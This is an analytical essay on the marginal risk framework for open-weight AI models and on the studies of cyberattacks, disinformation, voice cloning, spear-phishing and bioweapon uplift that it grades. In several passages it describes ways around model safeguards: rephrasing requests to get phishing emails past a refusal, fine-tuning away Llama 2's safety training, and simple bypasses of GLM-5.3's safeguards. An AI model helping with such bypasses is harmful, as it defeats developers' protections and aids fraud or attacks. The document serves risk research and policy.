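# The marginal risk framework for open AI models: its six steps and its review of seven kinds of misuse

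## What marginal risk means and the six steps for assessing it

The marginal risk framework is a six-step method for judging how much an openly released AI model adds to the risk that people will use AI to do harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set it out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and used it to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. They judged six incomplete, and four of those offered no evidence that open models had added any risk.

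A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kapoor and colleagues call a model open if its weights are widely available to download, and closed otherwise. Their examples of open models include Meta's language model Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. A model can be open even if its developer keeps the training data and code private and its license forbids some uses. People usually use a closed model through the developer's own service, where the developer can, at least in theory, restrict or block a user who abuses it.

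On this account, five properties set open models apart. More people can access them, because limits on who may download the weights are hard to enforce. Users can customize them much further, including by fine-tuning (further training on new data) that removes the safeguards. Users can also run them on their own hardware, without sending sensitive data to the developer. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Finally, the developer can do little to monitor or moderate their use, because by default it never sees the requests. These properties can bring both benefits and risks. For example, running a model locally lets a hospital keep patient records in house, but it also lets a fraudster work unobserved.

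By early 2024 these properties had become a policy question in Washington. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had offered to researchers who accepted a non-commercial license, leaked in March 2023. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive to object. That October the president signed an executive order requiring the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights, and the department was gathering views when the paper came out in February. European negotiators had also agreed to exempt open models from some duties under the EU's AI Act. Opponents of open release warned that it could help people make bioweapons, run scams and spread disinformation, while its defenders said it benefited research, competition and transparency.

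Stanford CRFM's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), the project's web page, lists 25 authors from 16 organizations. Most were academics, but several worked for organizations with a stake in openness. Joelle Pineau was at Meta, Yacine Jernite at Hugging Face (a site that hosts models for download), Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron at EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models), and Stefano Maffulli at the Open Source Initiative. The authors wrote in their own names, not for their employers. Still, they advise policymakers to consider further intervention only once research has shown a significant marginal risk. That standard suits organizations that release models, which is a reason to check the authors' grades against the studies themselves. The final version, with *Position* added at the start of its title, appeared in the proceedings of the International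 Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024.

### The six steps

The method borrows from threat modeling in computer security. Before choosing defenses, a security engineer writes down who might attack a system, by what route and with what resources. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that security engineers use the term for threats to a system, while AI researchers often use it for threats the system poses to others. Kapoor and colleagues use it in the second sense. They apply the six steps to one misuse vector at a time, meaning one specific way of using a model to do harm.

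**1. Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse vector, describes how someone would carry it out, and specifies who the threat actor is and what skills and money they have. A lone hacker and a state-sponsored team use different methods, so evidence that a model helps one may not apply to the other. Without this step, people can also disagree because they have different threats in mind. For instance, researchers often use "cybersecurity risk" to cover both writing malware and automatically searching for flaws in software, which need separate analyses.

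**2. Existing risk.** The analyst estimates how much harm of this kind already happens without open models. Criminals sent fraudulent emails and governments ran disinformation campaigns long before anyone could download a language model. An analyst who skips this step has no baseline to subtract, and so attributes all of the harm to open models.

**3. Existing defenses.** Defenses may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material. They can stop a harmful output before it does damage. If an email provider's filter catches fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, a model that writes such messages fluently adds less risk than you would expect from its fluency.

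**4. Evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst uses the earlier steps to judge what the model adds to what people could already do. Sometimes it adds nothing, as when it repeats biology that is on Wikipedia. In other cases it does something new, such as producing sexual images of a specific person after fine-tuning, or it produces a familiar harm in such volume that the police cannot keep up. Without this step, an analyst could mistake evidence that a model *can* do a harmful thing for proof that its release increased the danger. Kapoor and colleagues add that an analyst who compares an open model with a closed one offered through a developer's service has to examine how well the service's safeguards work, because users have found ways around those too.

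**5. Ease of defending against new risks.** Defenses change once a threat appears, and models can help to build them. The paper's examples are detectors for machine-written disinformation and better fuzzers, programs that hunt for bugs by feeding software unexpected inputs. An analysis that assumes society's defenses won't improve will overstate a risk that an easy fix would remove. The step can also count against open release when no practical defense is in sight. But it is the easiest of the six to abuse, because an optimist can count defenses that nobody has yet built or paid for.

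**6. Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states what the conclusion assumes about how fast models will improve, how cheap they will be to run, and how quickly threat actors will adapt. Readers can then tell which later developments would overturn the finding. For example, the paper judges the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding in software to be low, on the stated assumption that defenders will keep better access than attackers to the best tools.

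### How seven studies scored

For each misuse vector, the authors picked one past study that discussed openness. They chose Hazell (2023) for spear-phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient) and the relevant passages of a wider report on open release by Seger and colleagues (2023) for cyberattacks. They chose Musser (2023) for disinformation, Gopal and colleagues (2023) for biosecurity, and Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) for scams that use cloned voices. Lakatos (2023) covered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without consent, and Thiel and colleagues (2023) covered child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

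| Misuse vector | Study | 1. Threat | 2. Existing risk | 3. Existing defenses | 4. Marginal risk | 5. Ease of defense | 6. Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | Hazell | Full | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Seger and colleagues | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Disinformation | Musser | Full | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Full |
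| Biosecurity | Gopal and colleagues | Full | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Voice cloning | Ovadya and Whittlestone | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| NCII | Lakatos | Full | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| CSAM | Thiel and colleagues | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Of the 42 marks, 13 are full, 15 partial and 14 absent. The study of child abuse material by Thiel and colleagues received six of the full marks. The other six studies share seven, five for naming the threat and two for stating assumptions. None of those six fully covered any of steps 2 to 5, the steps that turn a worrying capability into an estimate of added harm.

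An incomplete grade means that a study, on its own, is not enough to show that open models have raised the risk to society. Kapoor and colleagues stress that it does not mean the study is flawed. They did not require the studies to compare open models with anything, so some lost marks for not answering a question outside their scope. A missing mark does not show that the risk is low either. The table grades only one study for each of the seven vectors, so its grades do not cover the wider research on any of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the risk of open models relative to closed ones among the field's uncertainties.

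### The choice of baseline

The main objection to the framework concerns the word "added". Added to what?

In an invented example, one kind of fraud does 100 units of harm a year before any AI model exists. The harm rises to 130 once criminals can use closed models, and to 140 after a developer releases an open model. The added risk is 40 compared with the world before AI, and 10 compared with the world with closed models. Both calculations are correct, but using 40 means blaming the open release for 30 units that closed models had already caused, and using 10 means treating those 30 units as normal.

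If four more developers each release an open model that adds another 10, annual harm reaches 180. Each of the five developers can truthfully report adding 10, and none has to report that harm has risen 80 percent since before AI. The figure of 10 also depends on how other companies behave. If safeguards on closed models weaken and those models alone raise harm to 138, the first open release, which still brings the total to 140, adds only 2.

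Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe this trap in the safety policies of the large AI developers. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk. They found that developers use the two inconsistently, and warned that under post-AI baselines each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to state their baseline, to be more open about risk factors, and to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it gets too high.

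The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the same pattern a "boiling frog" scenario, though it adds that better social defenses could hold marginal risk down even as models improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with the previous open release as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Ziosi and colleagues cite a rule in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, that also compares a new system with a baseline, the existing state of the art, but allows no increase in risk. Read strictly, this rule would have stopped the first of the five open releases in the example.

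A competitor's model is an especially awkward baseline for marginal risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk sensible in general but object to this use of it. They found that of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred in them, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, reserved the right to lower their own safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI set conditions, including that its safeguards would remain stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that extra caution does little to reduce the risk if an equally dangerous model is already available.

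Williams and colleagues reply that, for misuse, this holds only if bad actors know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. They doubt all three conditions. Switching from a closed model to an open one, for example, may take computing power and skill that an attacker lacks. Even with perfect assessments, they expect either a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone, or a slow build-up of risk that no single company notices. Their legal analogy is a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

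Some critics reject the idea that a danger can be excused because it adds little to existing risk. They argue that a laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic is not excused because a second laboratory is just as careless. They add that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by dividing it into smaller steps. The point about step size seems right, and the invented example supports it. The laboratory comparison fits accidents better than misuse. Two careless laboratories create two separate chances of an outbreak, whereas a second open model with the same abilities as the first may give a criminal little that is new.

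Kapoor and colleagues partly address the concern that marginal risk would have to be measured against the most recent model. Step 4 lets analysts use the status quo or other baselines, including hypothetical ones. When some readers took "marginal" to mean minor, they replied that they meant only the difference in risk compared with closed models and other technology, and agreed that this risk calls for proactive assessment.

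Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make a more positive case in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which discusses limits, set in advance, on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, they think the limit should usually apply to the increase that AI causes, because a limit on the total would count attacks that would have happened anyway. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether the baseline includes current AI systems, and note that if companies also count the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

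An assessment can keep the baseline fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this by first estimating the risk of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimating what the models add. Developers of open models have also begun to worry about cumulative risk. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use marginal risk to guide how much scrutiny a release gets. A model that surpasses the best closed models gets the most scrutiny, and one well below them gets a lighter check. They also warn that small increases in risk compound across releases, and tell developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

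The framework therefore survives the objection, but it is missing an instruction. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how much that release adds, while a government deciding whether AI has made fraud intolerable needs the total added since a fixed date. Step 4 permits both calculations but requires neither. An analyst could complete all six steps fully and honestly for each of the five releases in the example without ever calculating the total of 80.

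### Limits that the authors admit

Kapoor and colleagues do not present the six steps as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. The steps don't include a way to weigh added risk against the benefits of openness, such as wider research access and more competition, or to count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. Whether a model is worth releasing depends on these benefits as well as on how it scores on each misuse vector.

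The framework also covers only harms that somebody has already thought of, because step 1 begins with a named threat. It can show where different groups need to act together, but it gives them no reason to do so. Reducing the spread of intimate imagery, for instance, would take joint action by model developers, social media companies and the sites where people share customized models.

A footnote excludes scenarios in which AI systems themselves take over as speculative. The six steps would fit such scenarios poorly anyway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control has no ordinary baseline, since the risk does not exist without AI, and a comparison with web search or older software would be meaningless. One could still ask whether open release makes loss of control more likely than closed release does. Tse and colleagues left that risk out of their framework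 because they saw no substantial evidence of such an increase, and said they would add it if evidence appeared.

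## Cyberattacks, disinformation and voice cloning: argument and cost estimates

The studies of cyberattacks, disinformation and voice cloning relied on argument and cost estimates. These methods can explain how someone could use a model to cause harm and estimate what it would cost, but they cannot show that anyone has done so or that more people were harmed as a result.

### Cyberattacks: the 2023 argument and the 2024 verdict

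In the passages that Kapoor and colleagues graded, Seger and colleagues warned that people would use a model to write malware, software built to damage computers or break into them. They described this threat very broadly and named no particular attackers. They gave no figures for how common malware attacks already were or how much damage they did. They mentioned bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws, but did not estimate how much these help. They also cited no attack to which an open model had contributed. Nor did they compare the help a criminal could get from an open model such as Llama 2 with what the criminal could find through a search engine or get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

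Kapoor and colleagues then analyzed a narrower threat themselves, automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find flaws in other software. The attackers they consider range from lone hackers to state-sponsored teams. On existing risk, they note that an attacker needs only one usable flaw while a defender has to worry about all of them, and that attackers had automated tools, such as fuzzers and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing a system's defenses, long before language models. Existing defenses include some of the same tools, bug bounties, and layered protections that keep one flaw from exposing the whole system.

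At step 4, the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to find software flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. Closed models did not look much safer, because a programmer fixing code and a criminal attacking it can ask a model the same question, and a company that monitors its service will struggle to tell them apart. As an illustration, the authors showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the code from a recent security flaw, and both models spotted the problem.

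Step 5 favored the defenders. Language models had already helped OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, cover more code, and Google was using them to explain malware in its VirusTotal service. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than intruders do, so they gain more from analyzing warning signs at machine speed.

The conclusion that marginal risk was low depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep the better tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved.

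### GLM-5.3 and the three assumptions

Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 provides the best test of those assumptions so far. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.AI had trained it on cyber tasks in controlled environments. It released the weights on Hugging Face on August 28.

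KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports the developer's own scores. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, just ahead of two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). It trailed both at exploitation (turning a flaw into a working attack), but it had improved far more on its predecessor there, with its score on one such test, ExploitBench, rising from 24.4 to 54.4. Kapoor and colleagues had assessed only the finding of flaws. The first step of their framework treats building attacks as a separate threat, so their verdict of "low" did not cover exploitation, the ability that causes most of the worry about GLM-5.3.

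Outside testers also rate the model highly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for cyber capability in an assessment published on September 17. The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, which *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as the firm's strongest result for an open model.

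However, scores for finding flaws may overstate how well a model would do on private code it has never seen. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it had memorized in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that the firm examined. Sometimes the memorized code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already worked out. Irregular had noticed the same pattern in closed models, so their scores may be overstated too.

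In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that contrast because it sells closed models in competition with Z.AI. Irregular's tests independently support the GLM-5.3 result, since the model refused none of their 13 tasks. The Claude result comes from Anthropic's own tests, which used only simple techniques. If it holds up, closed services protect against misuse better than Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2024, and releasing an equally capable open model adds correspondingly more risk.

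*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment designed to mimic an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The researchers had GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, but preparation and early trials brought the total spent on Firefox above $100,000. A similar effort against Google's Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed.

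The relevant price depends on the attacker. Spread over six versions, the full spending comes to more than $16,000 each. A group that attacked every new version for a year would get much closer to $1,000, while a newcomer with one target would pay close to the full amount and might still fail. None of these figures is a marginal cost, because there is no price for attacking without the model to compare them with. Ament and colleagues write that such attacks used to require significant time and expertise, or special access to leading models, which suggests a large saving but doesn't measure it.

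So far, defenders have kept access to the better tools. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't mean that the gap has widened again. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) fits the same range. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the cyber ability of a closed model from February.

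Defenders have used this lead. In April Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But the head start was short, since GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

The Firefox experiment points to a weakness that the assumptions don't cover. GLM-5.3 worked from fixes Mozilla had already made, so better tools for finding those flaws would not have helped. Users were exposed because they had not yet received the fixes. Finding flaws faster could make this worse for a while, since each published fix shows attackers where to look. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest success took 12 hours.

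Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Layered protection also helped somewhat, because the model needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the other defenses in the most recent versions of the browser. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27 after the researchers reported it.

### Capability and harm

The third assumption, about the balance between attack and defense, is the hardest to check. Ament and colleagues make no claim about it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, tried to judge it from events. In early October he argued that little had visibly changed in the month or more since GLM-5.3's weights came out, despite warnings that a model this capable would be a disaster in the wrong hands. He also suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world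 would have been "more or less fine". He expected that more incidents would have followed, but that existing trouble would have accelerated rather than changed abruptly.

A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people began to call Black October, and hackers reportedly stole billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Writing on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software, and he is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for that. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. He fairly points out, about the Firefox result, that a working exploit is one of several steps and that the attacker still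 has to get people to visit the malicious page.

October's events don't settle the question. A disclosure is a flaw that somebody found and reported, so one would also expect a surge of them if defenders were using AI well. A theft is real harm, but it counts toward the marginal risk of open models only if the thieves used one and would have stolen less without it. Lambert himself considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator because the industry has a long history of hacks.

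Attacks are also harder to attribute to open models. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for signs of an attack, but the developer of an open model usually has no such records. Counts of attributed attacks therefore probably understate the role of open models, and a short list of known cases would be weak evidence that these models are safe.

The judgment that marginal risk was low was reasonable for models of Llama 2's generation. An analyst repeating the assessment for GLM-5.3 could no longer treat serious help to an unskilled attacker as hypothetical. How much harm results from that help is still unknown, as is how much of the harm closed models would have caused anyway.

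### Disinformation

Musser's 2023 study compared the costs of different ways to produce disinformation. The threat was that propagandists could use language models to produce cheap content for influence operations, which are organized campaigns to sway public opinion. Musser gave earlier examples of mass posting by the Chinese government and Russian agencies. Musser also stated the study's assumptions, including who the propagandists were, what open and closed models would cost them, and what they would have to spend to evade a closed provider's monitoring. The last of these is most relevant to openness, because a propagandist who runs a private copy of a model has no such monitoring to evade.

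Kapoor and colleagues accepted that models make disinformation cheaper to produce. They still marked the evidence of marginal risk as absent, partly because they thought distributing disinformation was likely to cost more than producing it. To distribute it, a campaign has to maintain user profiles and avoid the systems that social media companies use to detect suspicious behavior.

How much an open model helps a disinformation campaign depends on the share of the campaign's budget that goes to writing. Suppose the model cuts writing costs by 80 percent. If writing accounts for $10 of every $100 spent, the campaign saves 8 percent, and its old budget pays for about 9 percent more activity. If writing accounts for $60, the old budget pays for almost twice as much activity. In general, if writing makes up a share *w* of the total and a model removes a fraction *c* of the writing cost, the same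 money buys 1/(1 − *wc*) times as much. A network of accounts that posts short comments probably resembles the first case, and a set of fake news sites that needs fresh articles every day probably resembles the second.

The baseline also matters. If a closed model would have cut the $10 to $3, including the cost of evading its provider's monitoring, the open model accounts for only $1 of the $8 saved.

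Producing more content also doesn't necessarily bring more influence. Musser's evidence on past campaigns covered the number of posts, while Kapoor and colleagues asked whether such posts affect people and whether propagandists have a use for more of them. A campaign that already has more text than people will read gains little from producing text more cheaply. Kapoor and colleagues also faulted Musser's study for leaving out possible platform responses, such as looking for groups of accounts that behave alike or making it harder for bots to register. Those defenses depend on how accounts behave, so they can work just as well on machine-written text.

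In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model much weaker than later ones, in stages from February to November, partly because it feared large-scale disinformation. The company found no evidence of misuse during that period. This offers little reassurance about later models, since even the largest version of GPT-2 had only 1.5 billion weights and OpenAI could not see what people did with it on their own computers.

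Observed use would be better evidence than a cost model. If investigators found a propaganda network running an open model, they would know that at least one group considered it worth using. To estimate the marginal risk, they would still have to compare the network's audience before and after it adopted the model, or compare its audience with that of a similar campaign that used a closed model.

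### Voice cloning

Ovadya and Whittlestone's paper dates from 2019, well before most of the open models in this debate. Kapoor and colleagues took from it the threat of financial fraud with cloned voices, carried out by people with or without machine learning skills.

The study received partial marks where it raised an issue without fully assessing it. Ovadya and Whittlestone mentioned financial crime without estimating how much harm cloned voices were doing. They described the precautions that two companies, Lyrebird and Synthesia, had taken, but said little about whether these worked. They explained that openness could help criminals by letting them reproduce and modify published work, but made almost no direct comparison with closed models or other technology. They proposed delaying publication or withholding some of the materials, but did not work out how much risk either would remove.

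The result of the missing comparison depends on how careful the commercial services are. A downloadable model adds little if a scammer can clone a stranger's voice through a company's website without any checks, but it becomes the obvious way around the companies if they check whose voice it is and turn scammers away. Total losses from voice scams don't show which situation holds unless investigators also record which tool the scammer used.

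## Spear-phishing and biosecurity: demonstrations and trials

For spear-phishing and bioweapons, researchers tested models instead of relying on argument alone. Some ran demonstrations, in which a researcher asks a model for something harmful and examines the output. Others ran controlled trials, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. The difference between their results is the uplift. A demonstration shows what a model can produce, but it can't measure uplift because nobody attempts the task without the model.

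Most trials measure what AI adds to older tools by comparing a model with web search. To measure what openness adds, researchers would also have to give one group a closed model with its safeguards on and another group an open model with its safeguards removed. None of the trials described below did this.

### Spear-phishing

Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write emails to more than 600 British Members of Parliament, personalized with details from their Wikipedia pages. OpenAI trains GPT-4 to refuse to write phishing emails, but Hazell got around this by asking what makes such an email effective and putting the answer into the next request. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and completed the main steps in a few hours. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell did not report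 sending any of the emails.

Both models are closed, so the main experiment is not direct evidence about open ones. If anything, it suggests that fraudsters in 2023 had little need for an open model, since a closed service would write the emails cheaply despite its safeguards. Hazell tried one open model, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, on a sample email. On a superficial reading, the result seemed about as good as GPT-3.5's, but the model was more erratic and fell short of GPT-4. Hazell wrote that there was not yet much evidence that open language models could cause significant harm by helping cybercrime at scale.

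Kapoor and colleagues marked evidence of marginal risk as absent from the study because Hazell did not examine whether open models could help the emails get past email services' filters or operating systems' protections. A filter that stops 99 out of 100 emails would cut a campaign of 600 to six deliveries, and a sender whose messages keep getting blocked has to find new accounts. Writing would still be cheap, since at one cent an email, each delivered message would cost only a dollar to write. Without a figure for how many emails would arrive, nobody can turn Hazell's cost per email into a cost per victim.

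Trials with human readers provide some of the missing evidence. The newest, in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), measured how suspicious the emails looked to readers. One group read three emails written by a language model, and the other read three real phishing emails. Each group also read two harmless emails. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test the emails on the people they targeted, so the study has no click rates.

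*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared AI-generated emails with both control emails and emails written by human experts. In the control group, 12 percent of recipients clicked on a link. The rate was 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated AI emails, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person could edit. The fully automated emails therefore had a click rate 42 percentage points higher than the control emails, but no higher than the human experts' emails.

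The added danger therefore probably comes more from the lower cost of writing emails than from their persuasiveness. Hazell argued that personalized fraud used to take so much effort that it was profitable only against valuable targets, and that cheap writing makes it profitable against ordinary people too. That would mean more victims even if no single email worked better than before.

Neither trial compared groups using open models with groups using closed ones, so the effect of openness has to be inferred. Hazell pointed out that requests for phishing emails look much like requests for marketing emails, so a closed provider will struggle to refuse one and allow the other. A provider can still trace and ban a customer after a crime comes to light. Open models remove that protection, and nobody has measured how many campaigns tracing and banning stop.

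### The 2023 influenza hackathon

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at MIT. Seventeen people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They played a terrorist who was open about the plan. The organizers chose this virus because people today have enough immunity that it would probably not spread.

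Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open language model. The "Base" version kept Meta's safety training, and other developers had fine-tuned the "Spicy" version to ignore it. Participants could also search the web. The Base model refused almost every openly malicious request, while the Spicy model nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered all the necessary information, though one came very close. The Spicy model could answer the missing questions when the researchers asked them.

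The Base model's refusals stood in for those of a future model with near-perfect safeguards, so comparing it with the Spicy model was meant to show what society loses once anyone can remove those safeguards. Removing them can be cheap. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of making the Spicy model at $200, compared with $3 million to $6 million for training Llama 2 from scratch. But both versions were open and had much the same knowledge. The researchers found that the Base model could give the same help if users worked hard to trick it, and one participant used the Spicy model's advice to get past the Base model's refusals. Since everyone had access to both models and the web, the trial had no separate comparison group.

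Kapoor and colleagues marked four of the framework's steps as absent from the study. Most importantly, it had no comparison group with only internet access, so it could not show that the models helped at all. It also did not test how effective closed models' safeguards are, examine how a terrorist would proceed without AI, or offer evidence that the liability and insurance rules it proposed would work.

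Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the information was already on the internet. They claimed only that models let people understand it and judge a plan's feasibility faster. That is plausible, but measuring it would have required a comparison group with only the internet.

The fourth absent mark, for uncertainty and assumptions, looks harsh. Gopal and colleagues said that they were using refusals to simulate future safeguards and extrapolating from current models to more capable ones. They also conceded that openly releasing the models of 2023 arguably did not yet do more harm than good. They did not test these assumptions, but a partial mark would have been fairer because they stated them.

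### The RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024

In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues cite two trials that did include an internet-only group. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, describes a trial in which teams planned a biological attack with or without a language model. About 36 people took part in the main comparison, and judges scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time.

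The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, especially since the judges scored one plan per team rather than one per person. It is also weaker evidence about open models than about models that refuse, because participants used versions with safeguards and ran into refusals, whereas users of an open model can remove the safeguards. A separate team that concentrated on getting around the safeguards achieved the study's highest score. This is only one team, but its result suggests that models without safeguards could be more helpful for such planning.

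OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants, half of them experts with doctorates and half students. Some had only the internet, and others also had a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive.

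In a trial of this size, a real but moderate benefit could easily have come out as "not significant". If the 50 experts were split evenly into two groups, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual significance level only if that difference was at least about 2.8 × √(2/25), or 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a large effect.

The two trials therefore justify the criticism that Gopal and colleagues had not shown uplift, but they are weak evidence that there was none. Both also tested planning on paper, with models now several generations old. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack, which makes laboratory work more important to test than planning.

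### Laboratory and on-screen trials since 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the research group Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that model the process of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer.

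Only nine people completed the three core tasks, 4 of the 77 with models (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers had planned for far more successes, about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results leaned toward a benefit. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues ran that analysis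 after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial used closed models with the companies' safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, switched off. It is still relevant to open release because it approximates what novices could have done in 2025 if someone had released equally capable models without those filters. It did not measure how much less they would have achieved with the filters on.

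Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. One reading is that laboratory skill comes from watching and practicing, which text can't replace. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another. They found from the conversations and lab notebooks that the models had often given wrong advice. On one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but they found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21 percent of the 56 but 41 percent of the 29.

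The 41 percent figure may overstate the novices' ability, since those who got past the first obstacle were probably more able than the rest. But the reanalysis weakens the idea that hands-on skill alone held people back, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes. A repeat of the trial with those models could well find more uplift.

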